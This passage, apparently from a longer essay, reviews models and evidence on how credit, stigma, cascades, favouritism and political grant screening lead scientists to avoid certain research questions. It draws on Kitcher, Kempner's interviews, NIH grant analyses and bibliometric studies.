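This example uses Kitcher's method with invented numbers. A hundred researchers choose between two approaches. If *n* people work on approach one, its chance of success is 0.8(1 − e^(−0.05*n*)), which rises quickly with the first few people, then levels off towards 0.8. Approach two has the same formula with 0.4 in place of 0.8. Both approaches can succeed, and the community values the two successes equally, so it wants to maximize the sum of the two chances.

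1. The community does best when one more person would add the same amount to either approach. This happens when 0.04e^(−0.05*n*) = 0.02e^(−0.05(100−*n*)). Taking logarithms gives *n* = 50 + 10 ln 2, or about 57. With 57 people on approach one and 43 on approach two, the expected number of successes is 0.754 + 0.353, or 1.11.
2. Now suppose that researchers seek credit, and that everyone on a successful approach gets an equal share. At 57 and 43, each person on approach one can expect 0.754 ÷ 57, or 0.0132 units of credit, while each person on approach two can expect only 0.0082. People move to approach one until nobody gains by switching. They stop at 72 and 28, where everyone expects about 0.0108. Expected successes fall slightly, to 1.08.
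3. Finally, suppose that colleagues disapprove of approach two and give only half the normal credit for success there, a stigma penalty of 50%. The 28 people on it now expect about 0.0054 each, so most of them leave. The movement stops at 93 and 7, where everyone expects about 0.0085. Expected successes fall to 0.91.

A stigma penalty above about 59% would leave no one working on approach two, because even a lone researcher there, with nobody to share the credit, would expect to gain more by joining the others.

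Too many credit-seekers choose the better approach because each newcomer takes part of the credit that others would have received. The 72nd person on approach one adds only about 0.001 to the expected successes, but would add nearly 0.005 on approach two. This overcrowding still reduces the community's expected successes far less than the stigma does.

The cost also depends on whether the two approaches answer different questions. If they are independent routes to the same answer, a second success adds nothing, and the community should care only about the chance that at least one works:

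| People on approach one and approach two | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 57 and 43 | 1.11 | 84.1% |
| 72 and 28 | 1.08 | 84.5% |
| 93 and 7 | 0.91 | 81.7% |
| 100 and 0 | 0.79 | 79.5% |

The best division for a single answer is 68 and 32, which gives 84.6%, so the credit-seekers come very close to it. Stigma now lowers the result by less than three percentage points. It does much more damage when the disapproved approach would have found something the other cannot.

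Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that science's custom of rewarding only the first discoverer suits races to make the same discovery. A second discovery is worth little to society, so rewarding it would attract people to work that society does not need. Strevens treats the custom as a way to allocate effort among research programmes, whatever the motives of the people who follow it.

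The argument assumes that the first report is correct. Felipe Romero objects in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that many findings do not replicate, and that a rule rewarding only the first discoverer discourages scientists from checking them. For example, the journal that published Bem's precognition work refused to consider a replication of it.

### What the example leaves out

The example treats all researchers as equally able and lets them change approach without penalty. Its largest idealisation is that everyone knows each approach's chance of success. Kitcher defends this as a tidy version of rough judgements that scientists already make, such as the feeling that too many people are using one method. That defence is fair for two established methods, but people disagree about a taboo topic's chance of success, and the topic's bad reputation may influence their estimates.

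Underestimating an approach can lose many more expected successes than overestimating it. If approach two is really worthless, putting 43 people on it loses the community about 0.04 expected successes. If its prospects really are 0.4 and nobody works on it, the community loses about 0.31. This difference depends on approach one gaining little from its last 43 people, so it isn't a general argument for keeping people on every unpopular topic. If progress were slower, with 0.005 in place of 0.05 in both formulas, the community should put all 100 people on approach one.

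Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people use them. A researcher who switches to such a method alone gains nothing, so the whole community can get stuck on the popular one. His remedy is for the head of a laboratory to switch and bring a whole team along. A stigma penalty would be especially harmful here, because the seven researchers who remain on the stigmatized method might be too few to achieve anything.

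If researchers kept joining a crowded approach after the credit per person had fallen well below what they could get elsewhere, that would count against Kitcher's account. A defender could always reply that stigma reduces the credit for working on the alternatives, so testing the account would also require measuring that penalty separately, for instance by comparing the credit for equally good work on approved and disapproved topics.

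### How avoidance spreads without stigma

Researchers who do not know a question's prospects can look at what their colleagues do. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people who do this can all make the same mistake. They called the process an informational cascade.

Suppose a question is worth studying, but at first everyone thinks it equally likely to be worthless. Researchers decide one after another whether to work on it. Each forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and can see earlier researchers' choices but not their impressions. When the evidence is balanced, a researcher follows their own impression.

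1. The first researcher gets a bad impression and avoids the question.
2. The second also gets a bad impression and avoids it.
3. The third gets a good impression, but infers two bad ones from the others' choices. Two outweigh one, so the third researcher avoids the question too.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have avoided it in any case, and so learns nothing from that choice. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone afterwards.

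The first two researchers are both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next pair starts over, so in the long run the community wrongly avoids a good question about 16% of the time. A hundred researchers who pooled their impressions would almost never make this mistake, but in a cascade all hundred may avoid a question because of what two of them thought.

Nobody in this example loses credit for working on the question. Researchers facing a stigma penalty may avoid a question they privately think is good, while researchers in a cascade believe the question is poor. Because a cascade is based on so little information, one convincing public result can end it, but the same result may not help a researcher whose colleagues disapprove of the subject.

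Real researchers can also talk to each other and read the reasons for a rejection. A cascade is a poor explanation when the people who avoid a topic have evidence of their own. Physicists who rejected cold fusion, for example, could cite failed attempts to replicate it from many laboratories. A cascade is more plausible when most people dismiss a topic because "nobody serious works on it" and turn out to have no other reason.

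### Evaluators who favour their own side

In a cascade, people judge honestly from poor information. In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (2018), the economists Akerlof and Michaillat add slight favouritism among the gatekeepers who decide on permanent posts. Their model does not require the eminent speculators in Lau and Michel's vicious cycle.

Every tenured scientist in the model holds one of two paradigms, which are broad theories that guide research. One paradigm describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Tenured scientists train students, who keep their teacher's paradigm for life. A randomly chosen tenured scientist then evaluates each student for tenure. Students who get tenure train students of their own, and the rest leave.

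Without favouritism, only the quality of the work counts. Candidates with the better paradigm tend to do better work, but luck and skill matter too. Let α be the probability that a candidate with the better paradigm fails, and β the probability that a candidate with the worse paradigm succeeds. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β the power of the science, meaning its ability to reject candidates with the worse paradigm.

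Now let evaluators favour their own side by a fraction ε. They reduce α or β by that fraction when the error would hurt their side, and increase it when the error would help. The worse paradigm can win only if power is below α + ε/(1 + ε). Even then, it wins only if the better paradigm starts with less than this share of the tenured posts:

σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β) / ((α + β)ε)]

For example, take α = 0.45, β = 0.5 and favouritism of 10%. The threshold is then about 24%:

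| Share of evaluators with the better paradigm | Better-paradigm candidates who get posts | Worse-paradigm candidates who get posts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.4% | 54.0% |
| 24% | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 50.0% |

Below the threshold, supporters of the worse paradigm get posts more often, so their share grows and they evaluate more of the next candidates, until the better paradigm disappears. If power rose from 50% to 60%, the better paradigm would win from any starting share above zero.

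The economist Milton Friedman argued that a lack of experiments slows the removal of false theories but does not prevent it. Akerlof and Michaillat find that this is true if evaluators are impartial, but that with even a little favouritism, a false theory can survive permanently when tests are weak.

Akerlof and Michaillat's historical cases partly support their model. Few astronomers accepted Copernicus's moving Earth until Galileo's telescope provided much stronger tests, more than sixty years after Copernicus published the idea. But the medical cases fit only if low power is defined broadly. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis found that pneumonia patients bled early in their illness died 76% more often than those bled later, yet doctors went on bleeding patients for decades. Akerlof and Michaillat count this as low power because medicine did not use such evidence when admitting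 new doctors. If power can be low both when evidence is missing and when people ignore it, the model can explain almost any lasting error.

In the model, scientists also never change their minds. Yet computer-vision researchers took up neural networks after 2012 faster than a new generation could have replaced the old one. The image-recognition result was a powerful test, as the model requires, but it changed the minds of researchers who already had posts.

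The clearest evidence against the model would be a field with weak tests and known favouritism where a small minority still grew steadily without any improvement in the tests. Evidence that evaluators are impartial between equally good candidates from rival schools would also count against the model, because favouritism is the main cause it proposes.

### Mavericks and followers

The models so far offer researchers only two options. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists searching a landscape of 10,201 squares. Each square stands for one approach to a topic, including the question, instruments, methods and background theory. A square's height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn there. The landscape is mostly flat, with two hills. Scientists start on the flat part and can learn a square's height only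 by visiting it or from a neighbour who has visited it.

Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. Controls ignore everyone else and try to walk uphill. Followers prefer neighbouring squares that others have already visited and found better. Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited.

Mavericks found the peaks quickly, and followers hardly moved. After 1,000 rounds, 400 followers had explored only 17% of the hills. With ten mavericks added, the group had explored 28% after 500 rounds. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers, and that a good community has many followers and a few mavericks. Yet a population made up entirely of mavericks did very well in their simulations. They recommended a mixture only because they assumed that being a maverick costs more, and they did not include costs in the simulation.

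Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the computer code and found serious errors in two of the three rules. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was higher than their own. The code used "greater than or equal to" in place of "greater than", so a follower on flat ground took one step, returned to the square it had just left, and went back and forth for ever. Controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. Correcting the errors changed the results for groups of ten:

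| Scientists | Original: runs that found both peaks | Original: average rounds | Corrected: runs that found both peaks | Corrected: average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | none succeeded | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

The averages cover only successful runs. Mavericks also did worse in the new version, although Alexander and colleagues reported no error in the mavericks' rule.

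They then counted separately what the followers and the mavericks explored. A hundred followers covered 23% of the hills on their own, and the followers' share was 21% with 50 mavericks among them. The mixed group made more progress only because the mavericks had explored some squares too. The claim that mavericks stimulate followers had come from a programming mistake that left followers stuck.

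Alexander and colleagues also doubted that any single landscape could answer the question. Another of their simulations represented a scientist's beliefs as a string of zeros and ones, where the value of each belief depends on several others. When similar sets of beliefs had similar values, scientists who copied each other's improvements progressed faster, in one case needing about 250 steps on average, compared with nearly 1,000 for a scientist working alone. When the values of similar sets were unrelated, copying made almost no difference, because a change that helps one scientist may not help another who holds different beliefs. Nobody knows which of these two kinds of landscape better describes a real field.

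The idea that explorers and followers need each other may still be right. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, blamed Weisberg and Muldoon's modelling choices and built a different landscape on which dividing the labour does help, though not under all conditions. The claim could be tested in a real field by checking whether conventional researchers change their questions or methods after an unconventional group opens a new area nearby. If they don't, the unconventional group has not stimulated them. Publication records can help measure how much risk scientists take, but whoever runs the test still has to decide which approaches count as neighbours.

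### When less communication helps

In the landscape models, followers choose where to search. The philosopher Kevin Zollman instead studied how researchers share results. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), he found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's experiments, although it takes longer to agree.

The situation in his model is like that of a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. They all know that the old drug works half the time. The new one works either slightly more or slightly less often, and each doctor begins with a random degree of confidence in it. In every round, the doctors prescribe the drug they think is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

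Suppose the new drug really is better, but by chance it produces a run of poor results. If all the doctors see every result, they may all give it up at once, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two colleagues, some miss the poor results, keep prescribing the drug and may later persuade the rest. A research question can stay abandoned for the same reason, because only people who work on it can produce results that would bring others back.

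The effect depends on the model's parameters. Zollman gave the better drug a success rate of 50.1%, compared with 50% for the other. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings, with groups of 4 to 100 doctors, success rates of up to 70% and varying numbers of patients per doctor in each round. Reduced communication helped only when there were few doctors, each treated few patients per round, and the drugs were almost equally effective; in other settings it only slowed the doctors down.

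This makes the result more relevant to a small field that studies faint effects than to science in general. Even there, researchers could make a run of bad luck less likely, without keeping anyone ignorant, by collecting larger samples before drawing conclusions.

Stubbornness can preserve diversity too, since a doctor with strong initial confidence in the new drug takes longer to give it up. But the community eventually has to agree, and Wu and O'Connor point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022) that the mechanisms that preserve diversity can also delay the acceptance of a successful theory. A field benefits from disagreement while the evidence is weak, but benefits less once one option is clearly better.

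Some evidence comes from real people. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which groups solved problems over several rounds. People who could always see each other's answers explored too little, though they all benefited when someone found a good solution. Groups did best when members saw each other's answers only every third round, which gave them time to explore alone and a chance to copy each other.

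The participants were searching for good solutions rather than judging which of two uncertain options was better, so the experiment tests Zollman's explanation only indirectly. A closer test would offer small groups two options with nearly equal success rates and randomly vary who sees whose results. Zollman's model predicts that when each round also yields little data, sparsely connected groups will choose the better option more often than fully connected ones. If fully connected groups did at least as well, the model would be wrong about people in these conditions.

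## What researchers say they avoid

Researchers who expect to be stigmatized for working on a question may drop it without telling anyone, so sociologists and psychologists have asked them what they avoid and why.

### Interviews about forbidden knowledge

In 2002 and 2003 the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 41 American academics about "forbidden knowledge", meaning knowledge too taboo, sensitive or controversial to produce. She and her colleagues had approached 95 people, mostly chosen at random from top-ranked departments. The interviewees included sociologists, microbiologists, neuroscientists, industrial psychologists, drug and alcohol researchers and one computer scientist.

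Kempner, Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz published the first results in *Science* in 2005. They grouped the researchers into seven fields, though a later account sorts the same people into six. About 42% said critics had publicly targeted their work, according to Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?*. CBS News reported that half felt constrained by formal limits, such as the ban on federal money for most embryonic stem cell research, and even more by unspoken rules.

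*Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) reports that researchers learn the unspoken rules largely from stories about colleagues who got into trouble. One drug and alcohol researcher thought it unwise to study whether alcoholics can learn to drink in moderation, because a colleague had lost state funding for such a study and left the field. Some stories were famous, such as the row over *The Bell Curve*, a book on intelligence and inequality. Others were known only within one department, but researchers said these influenced them just as much.

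The constraint people mentioned most often was the mere expectation of punishment. One drug researcher said that paying cocaine addicts to stay clean worked very well, yet his group had repeatedly decided not to study it. He imagined the story on the front page of the local paper, though he could point to no actual scandal. An industrial psychology student had to change her thesis topic because companies would not let her ask their employees about sexual harassment.

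Colleagues can discourage research as much as outsiders do. Of the 41 academics, 39% said that they or their colleagues had chosen not to pursue or publish something because it went against the dogmas of their discipline. A psychologist said that anyone who studied extrasensory perception would "hear whispers in the hall". Yet 37 of the 41 disagreed that a journal should reject a paper because its results clash with society's norms.

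The interviews are better evidence of how avoidance happens than of how common it is. Kempner began by asking for a prominent example of forbidden knowledge, which invited famous stories and may partly explain why stories seemed more important than formal rules. She also interviewed only successful academics. Kempner and colleagues concede that people can't report avoiding questions that never occurred to them.

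### The 2003 grant list

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. In October Republicans asked the NIH's director to justify ten grants, and a committee staffer then mistakenly sent his office a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant, judged them all scientifically sound and cancelled none.

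Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied how the researchers reacted. She interviewed 30 of them, 64% of those she approached, and then sent a survey to all 162 people involved in the controversy. The 82 who replied, or 51%, reported these changes:

- 51% removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of later applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'."
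- 7% reframed their studies to make them less politically sensitive. One switched from single people with minority sexual preferences to married heterosexual couples.
- 17%, or about 14 people, dropped studies or chose not to renew them.
- Four people changed careers. Two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research.

A researcher who only changes the wording can still study the same question, so the 51% overstates the effect on which questions researchers choose. But it was not always clear whether a change affected only the wording. NIH staff often recommended the new words, and one researcher said that following such advice could mean doing a different project.

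Over half of the respondents thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only a third thought their own chances had fallen. Kempner attributes the difference to their belief that careful wording would protect them. About a tenth felt pride at being on the list, and some said the attack had strengthened their commitment, but even these researchers censored themselves.

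The respondents were recalling decisions from up to three years earlier. Kempner counted only the changes they blamed on the controversy, but she had no comparison group of similar researchers not on the list, so some of the studies might have ended anyway. The people who replied may also have been unusual. Three researchers refused to take part because they feared someone would subpoena the data, while eight were eager to talk.

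### Keyword screening in 2025

In January 2025 the US government began screening research grants under executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and what it called gender ideology. Newspapers soon published lists of flagged words, including "women" and "climate crisis". The National Science Foundation says it has no prescribed list of words to avoid. But a graduate student who studied how alligators and crocodiles nest told Scienceline (*Gold standard science*, 2025) that they got a grant back on appeal only after removing words such as "biodiversity" and "female".

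SciOPS, a survey project at Arizona State University, questioned 280 scientists at 131 universities, according to Ground News' *We Asked US Researchers How the Trump Administration's Science Policies Have Affected Them*. SciOPS's summary reports that 55% had edited keywords in their proposals, close to Kempner's 51%. *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, the survey team's article in Techdirt, reports that almost half had reframed research topics and more than a third had abandoned plans on at least one topic.

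These figures for changed topics are much higher than Kempner's, perhaps because the government was now cancelling grants as well as criticising them. But the surveys asked different people different questions. In a poll of 760 political scientists, a fifth said they were not studying certain topics, according to Times Higher Education's *US scholars self-censoring due to fear of being harassed* (2025).

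Angry or frightened people may also be more likely to answer such surveys. Scientific societies sent one to tens of thousands of ecologists and marine scientists and received nearly 1,400 replies, The Wildlife Society reports. A larger survey, Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026), drew 4,003 responses in autumn 2025. It also asked about state laws that restrict teaching on topics such as race. It found that researchers in education, nursing and allied health were more likely than others to have changed their plans because of state policy, and that mathematicians were less likely to have avoided topics. These differences between fields make it less likely that the answers reflect only general discontent.

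Grant texts can be checked without relying on anyone's memory. Government Executive (2026) reports that the number of NSF grants mentioning "climate change" in their title or abstract fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025. The agency approved fewer grants on the subject, but mentions of "extreme weather" rose. Trent Ford, Illinois's state climatologist, told Grist that he now writes "weather extremes" in proposals, though leaving out climate change "feels dirty".

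NIH officials themselves demanded many of the wording changes in grant descriptions. Under guidance from March 2025, they were to ask for new text when a project did not support DEI activities but its description contained DEI language. In *Still funded, no longer counted*, Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026) followed 5,461 continuing grants whose summaries contained terms that the NIH later screened for. Within a year, 39.7% of the summaries had lost every such term, compared with 0.08% the year before.

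The edits also changed the government's statistics, because the NIH uses software to sort grants by their text. Among continuing projects classed as minority health research, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. The latter projects kept their funding, but anyone counting grants in the category would think that the NIH had dropped most of them. Reviewers compared 70 pairs of old and new summaries and found that 49 of the new ones had recast the aims concerning the group, but Xie and colleagues could not tell from the edited text whether the research itself had changed.

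Some of the change came before the orders. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes an analysis of 17,701 NIH grants, in which the use of diversity words halved between October and November 2024. Researchers may have been preparing for a new government, or the mix of grants may have changed.

The best evidence that researchers changed their questions comes from economics, where authors post working papers before journals review them. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) collected 28,081 papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. They compared economists at American universities that depend more and less on federal research money. After the screening began, the share of papers using flagged words in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the more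 dependent universities. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned one of these topics.

The decline also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal funding, so cancelled grants cannot easily explain it. Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship is the likelier cause. However, when they classified authors only by their own university, and not by where most of their team worked, the decline shrank to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. Eighteen months is also a short time to choose a new question and finish a paper on it, so some economists may have delayed papers they had already written.

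### Psychologists and ten disputed claims

Politicians caused the trouble in 2003 and 2025, but professors also worry about one another. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues interviewed 41 scholars in early 2021 to identify conclusions psychologists considered taboo. They then invited 4,603 professors at 133 universities to take an anonymous survey about ten of these conclusions, and 470 (just over 10%) replied.

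The professors rated each claim from 0 to 100 on three scales: how confident they were that it was true, how reluctant they would be to share their view of it in a professional setting, and how strongly the field should discourage research on it. Clark and colleagues took no position on whether the claims were true. The average answers were:

| Claim (shortened) | Belief | Reluctance | Discourage research |
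|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual coercion probably evolved because it gave some men an evolutionary advantage | 53 | 50 | 18 |
| Transgender identity is sometimes a product of social influence | 54 | 47 | 11 |
| Racial bias is not the main cause of higher crime rates among Black Americans | 47 | 44 | 7 |
| Biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people | 66 | 43 | 9 |
| Academia discriminates against Black people | 59 | 42 | 6 |
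| Genes explain at least 10% of race differences in intelligence test scores | 29 | 40 | 23 |
| Gender bias is not the main reason for the shortage of women in science and engineering | 45 | 38 | 9 |
| The social sciences discriminate against conservatives | 52 | 35 | 6 |
| Men and women differ psychologically because of evolution | 66 | 34 | 9 |
| Demographic diversity at work often leads to worse performance | 21 | 26 | 9 |

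For each of the ten claims, some professors were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. For nine of them, those who believed the claim were more reluctant to speak, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.50. Even at 0.50, belief accounts for only a quarter of the variation in reluctance. The exception was the claim about discrimination against Black people in academia, where those who doubted it were more reluctant.

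Professors who probably had tenure were about as reluctant as the rest, averaging 40 compared with 41. The professors worried far more about ostracism and attacks on social media, which tenure does not prevent, than about losing their jobs. John Bell, by contrast, had assumed that a permanent post would protect Alain Aspect.

The professors expressed little support for punishing a scholar who offered a genetic or evolutionary explanation for race or gender differences, rating their support for ostracism at 15 out of 100 and for dismissal at 6. Either they overestimate how hostile their colleagues are, or a few hostile colleagues are enough to frighten them. The survey had no question about what they thought others believed, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

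It also asked about speaking, which is a different decision from choosing what to study. A professor who keeps quiet about a claim at a conference might still run experiments on it, or might have no interest in studying it.

### How silence can look like agreement

If people on one side of a question speak less often than people on the other, listeners will misjudge how many are on each side. Suppose that 40 of 100 professors believe a claim and 60 doubt it. If 30% of the believers and 60% of the doubters say what they think, a listener hears from 12 believers and 36 doubters. Believers then make up 25% of the speakers, compared with 40% of the professors.

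More generally, let *p* be the share who believe the claim, *a* the chance that a believer speaks and *b* the chance that a doubter speaks. The share of speakers who support the claim is then *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). A listener who hears 25% support cannot work out the true share without knowing the ratio of *a* to *b*, which silent people don't reveal. Some believers who still speak may also conclude that they are nearly alone and stop, which makes the doubters' majority look even larger.

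Unlike researchers in an informational cascade, these professors keep their own opinions and only hide them, so an anonymous survey can uncover their disagreement. But the survey will miss some of it if the most cautious professors don't reply, which is a serious worry when nine in ten didn't.

Researchers who keep a minority view to themselves can still be wrong. Their silence distorts a count of opinions more than a conclusion based on experiments that anyone can repeat. The case against cold fusion, for instance, did not depend on how many physicists spoke up. Silence does more harm when it also keeps people from running the experiments or publishing the results.

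### Money without conditions

Fast Grants gave scientists money for research on COVID-19 in 2020, often within days. Its founders later asked recipients what they would do if they could spend all their existing funding as they liked. The programme had made more than 260 grants, and 81 recipients answered. Future (2021) published the results:

- 78% would change their research programme "a lot".
- 81% said their research would become more ambitious.
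- 62% would work outside their usual field.
- 44% would pursue more hypotheses that others consider unlikely.

The last figure comes closest to measuring avoided questions, but a hypothesis can be unlikely without being disreputable. Researchers may also want freedom from deadlines, paperwork or the boundaries of their field. They were answering a funder that had just helped them and openly criticised the NIH's methods, and they could promise ambition in a survey without having to act on it. Still, many of these scientists worked at leading universities, and most of them thought their funders were steering them away from their best ideas.

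Researchers may have been wrong about which ideas were best. None of these surveys asked independent reviewers to judge the work that people had avoided. In Kempner's interviews, a study of extrasensory perception and a study of payments to cocaine addicts both count as avoided research, though the second had much better evidence behind it. One microbiologist told her that nobody in their right mind would propose a study of the genetics of race, but within a few years researchers were working on it.

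The 2003 list provides slightly more evidence about whether the abandoned studies were sound. The NIH had judged all of those researchers' existing grants to be sound, so at least some of the studies they dropped probably were too. One abandoned proposal, on men who have sex with men, had already been reviewed and needed only revision, but Kempner's study does not record its score.

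## What publication records, grant records and reviewer trials show

Surveys depend on who replies and what they remember. People who study science can avoid both problems by counting what scientists published, checking which grants survived, or giving the same proposals to different reviewers. These methods cover many more scientists than Kempner interviewed, but they mostly measure whether work is novel or risky, not whether anyone disapproves of it.

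### Novelty and taboo

A novelty penalty is the disadvantage a proposal with unfamiliar ideas has against an equally good one with familiar ideas. A topic can be taboo without being new. Parapsychologists have run card-guessing experiments since the 1930s, so another one would contain little that is new, but it could still damage a psychologist's reputation. The discovery of the J/psi particle, on the other hand, was novel but did not harm its discoverers.

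A reviewer may mark down an unfamiliar idea only because they doubt it will work. A successful pilot experiment can resolve that doubt, whereas more data did not help Kinsey with Congress.

In 1985, Stephen Ceci, Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin published a direct test of whether reviewers disapprove of certain topics. They sent invented proposals to 157 university committees that approve research on human subjects. The proposals all treated participants the same way, but some had politically sensitive aims, such as looking for racial discrimination in hiring. The committees were twice as likely to reject the sensitive proposals, and the main reason they gave was the findings' possible political impact. These committees are supposed to protect the people in a study, so a grant panel judging scientific merit may decide differently.

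Most larger studies rely on computer counts of keywords and citations. They provide only indirect evidence about stigma, because a computer cannot count disapproval in the same way.

### A map of chemicals

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) studied topic choice using about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical articles. The library's staff label each article with the chemicals it deals with. Foster and his colleagues built a network of these chemicals, linking any two that appeared in the same article. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and nearly 85 million links. They used a computer program to divide it into clusters of chemicals that often appear together, which roughly correspond to subfields.

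They could now classify each link in a new article by comparing it with the network from earlier years:

- A jump involves a chemical that is new to the network.
- A new consolidation links two known chemicals from the same cluster for the first time.
- A new bridge links two known chemicals from different clusters for the first time.
- A repeat consolidation or repeat bridge covers a pair that earlier articles have already linked.

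Between 1983 and 2008, repeats made up 85.8% of the links, new links between known chemicals 12.4%, and jumps 1.8%. These shares hardly changed from year to year, even though the number of unexplored pairs of chemicals rose from 22 times the number of known links in 1983 to 188 times in 2008. Foster and colleagues concluded that scientists were increasingly concentrating on established knowledge.

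The researchers accept that scientists can dismiss most of the unexplored pairs of chemicals without an experiment, but nobody knows how many are worth testing. An article that repeats a known link may also ask something new about it. Two chemicals can also appear together in an article by accident, so some links mean little.

When one research strategy was ten times less likely than another, articles that used the rarer one received 2.26 more citations on average in their first three years. Their citation counts also varied more, so choosing a rare strategy was riskier.

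To find out whether the risk is worth taking, Foster and his co-authors multiplied the average citations for each kind of article by the chance that such a project gets published. The average citations in the table below are theirs. The last column assumes, for illustration, that 80% of projects that only repeat known links lead to a publication.

| Kind of article | Average citations | Chance of publication needed to match a repeat |
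|---|---|---|
| Only repeats known links | 8.38 | 80% |
| Contains a new link but no new chemical | 11.00 | 61% |
| Contains a new chemical | 12.90 | 52% |

They thought it unlikely that projects with new links or chemicals succeed this often. If they were right, a scientist who wants as many citations as possible should repeat known links. But failed projects produce no abstracts, so the failure rates are a guess. If two-thirds of projects with new links reach publication, the scientist should pursue new links instead.

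Prizes may explain why scientists take these gambles at all. Foster and his colleagues collected 241,176 articles by 7,594 winners of 137 prizes, and found more jumps and new consolidations in them than in ordinary articles. This fits the theory that the hope of credit leads researchers to spread out across different approaches. But this kind of evidence is prone to survivorship bias, because a list of prizewinners omits everybody who took the same risks and lost. Foster and his colleagues raise the possibility that the winners were simply luckier.

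In a later paper, *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, some of the same researchers studied the effects of this caution. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues found that biomedical scientists mostly explore around molecules already known to be important. They modelled science as the gradual uncovering of a network and concluded that this habit probably helps careers but slows discovery, especially in mature fields. They recommend more risk and less repetition. But less repetition would also mean fewer checks on earlier results, and the failed replications in psychology suggest that such checks are worth having.

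### Genes that few people study

Biologists also concentrate on a small share of human genes. Of the roughly 20,000 that carry instructions for proteins, about 2,000 account for most papers. To find out why, Thomas Stoeger and colleagues at Northwestern University trained a computer model to predict the number of papers on each gene from its chemical, physical and biological properties, such as its length and how active it is in commonly used cells (*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, 2018).

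A small set of these properties predicted much of the difference in attention. Adding information about related genes in laboratory animals let the model also predict when scientists first reported on a gene and how much NIH money went to research on it. Many of the properties made genes easy to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s. Biologists now have much better tools, and whole-genome surveys have linked some of the ignored genes to disease, but attention still largely follows the old pattern.

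Streetlighting means working on what is easy to study instead of what most needs solving. The name comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. The practice was sensible while researchers lacked the means to study the other genes, but it became harder to defend once they had them. Physicists similarly went on treating hidden variables as untestable after Bell had supplied a test.

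Stoeger's team also found that doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on the least studied genes were about half as likely to later run their own laboratory. Studying an obscure gene isn't considered disreputable. These researchers may have been held back by having fewer ready-made materials, slower results and fewer colleagues to cite them, or they may have started out in weaker laboratories. An unpopular topic can therefore badly damage a young scientist's career without any stigma, so poor careers among the people who study a question don't prove that the question is taboo.

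### After a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea on the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* From a list of 12,935 elite researchers, they identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. The median age at death was 61, and about four in ten died suddenly.

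They needed to define the small subfields these scientists had worked in without relying on who cited or collaborated with whom. The head of a life sciences laboratory is usually listed as the last author, so they took every paper from the scientist's final five years on which he or she was last author. They then found related papers through PubMed, the National Library of Medicine's search service, which compares keywords and the words in titles and abstracts. Each paper and its related papers formed one subfield. For example, a 1998 paper on yeast from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died of cancer in 2003, had 72 related papers.

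This produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues identified 31,142 subfields of living stars. They started from papers in the same journals and years, with similar numbers of authors and citations, by scientists of similar age. The two groups of subfields developed in much the same way until the deaths. The researchers did not count the star's own papers.

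After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. NIH grants followed the same pattern. The subfield's total output rose by about 5%, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

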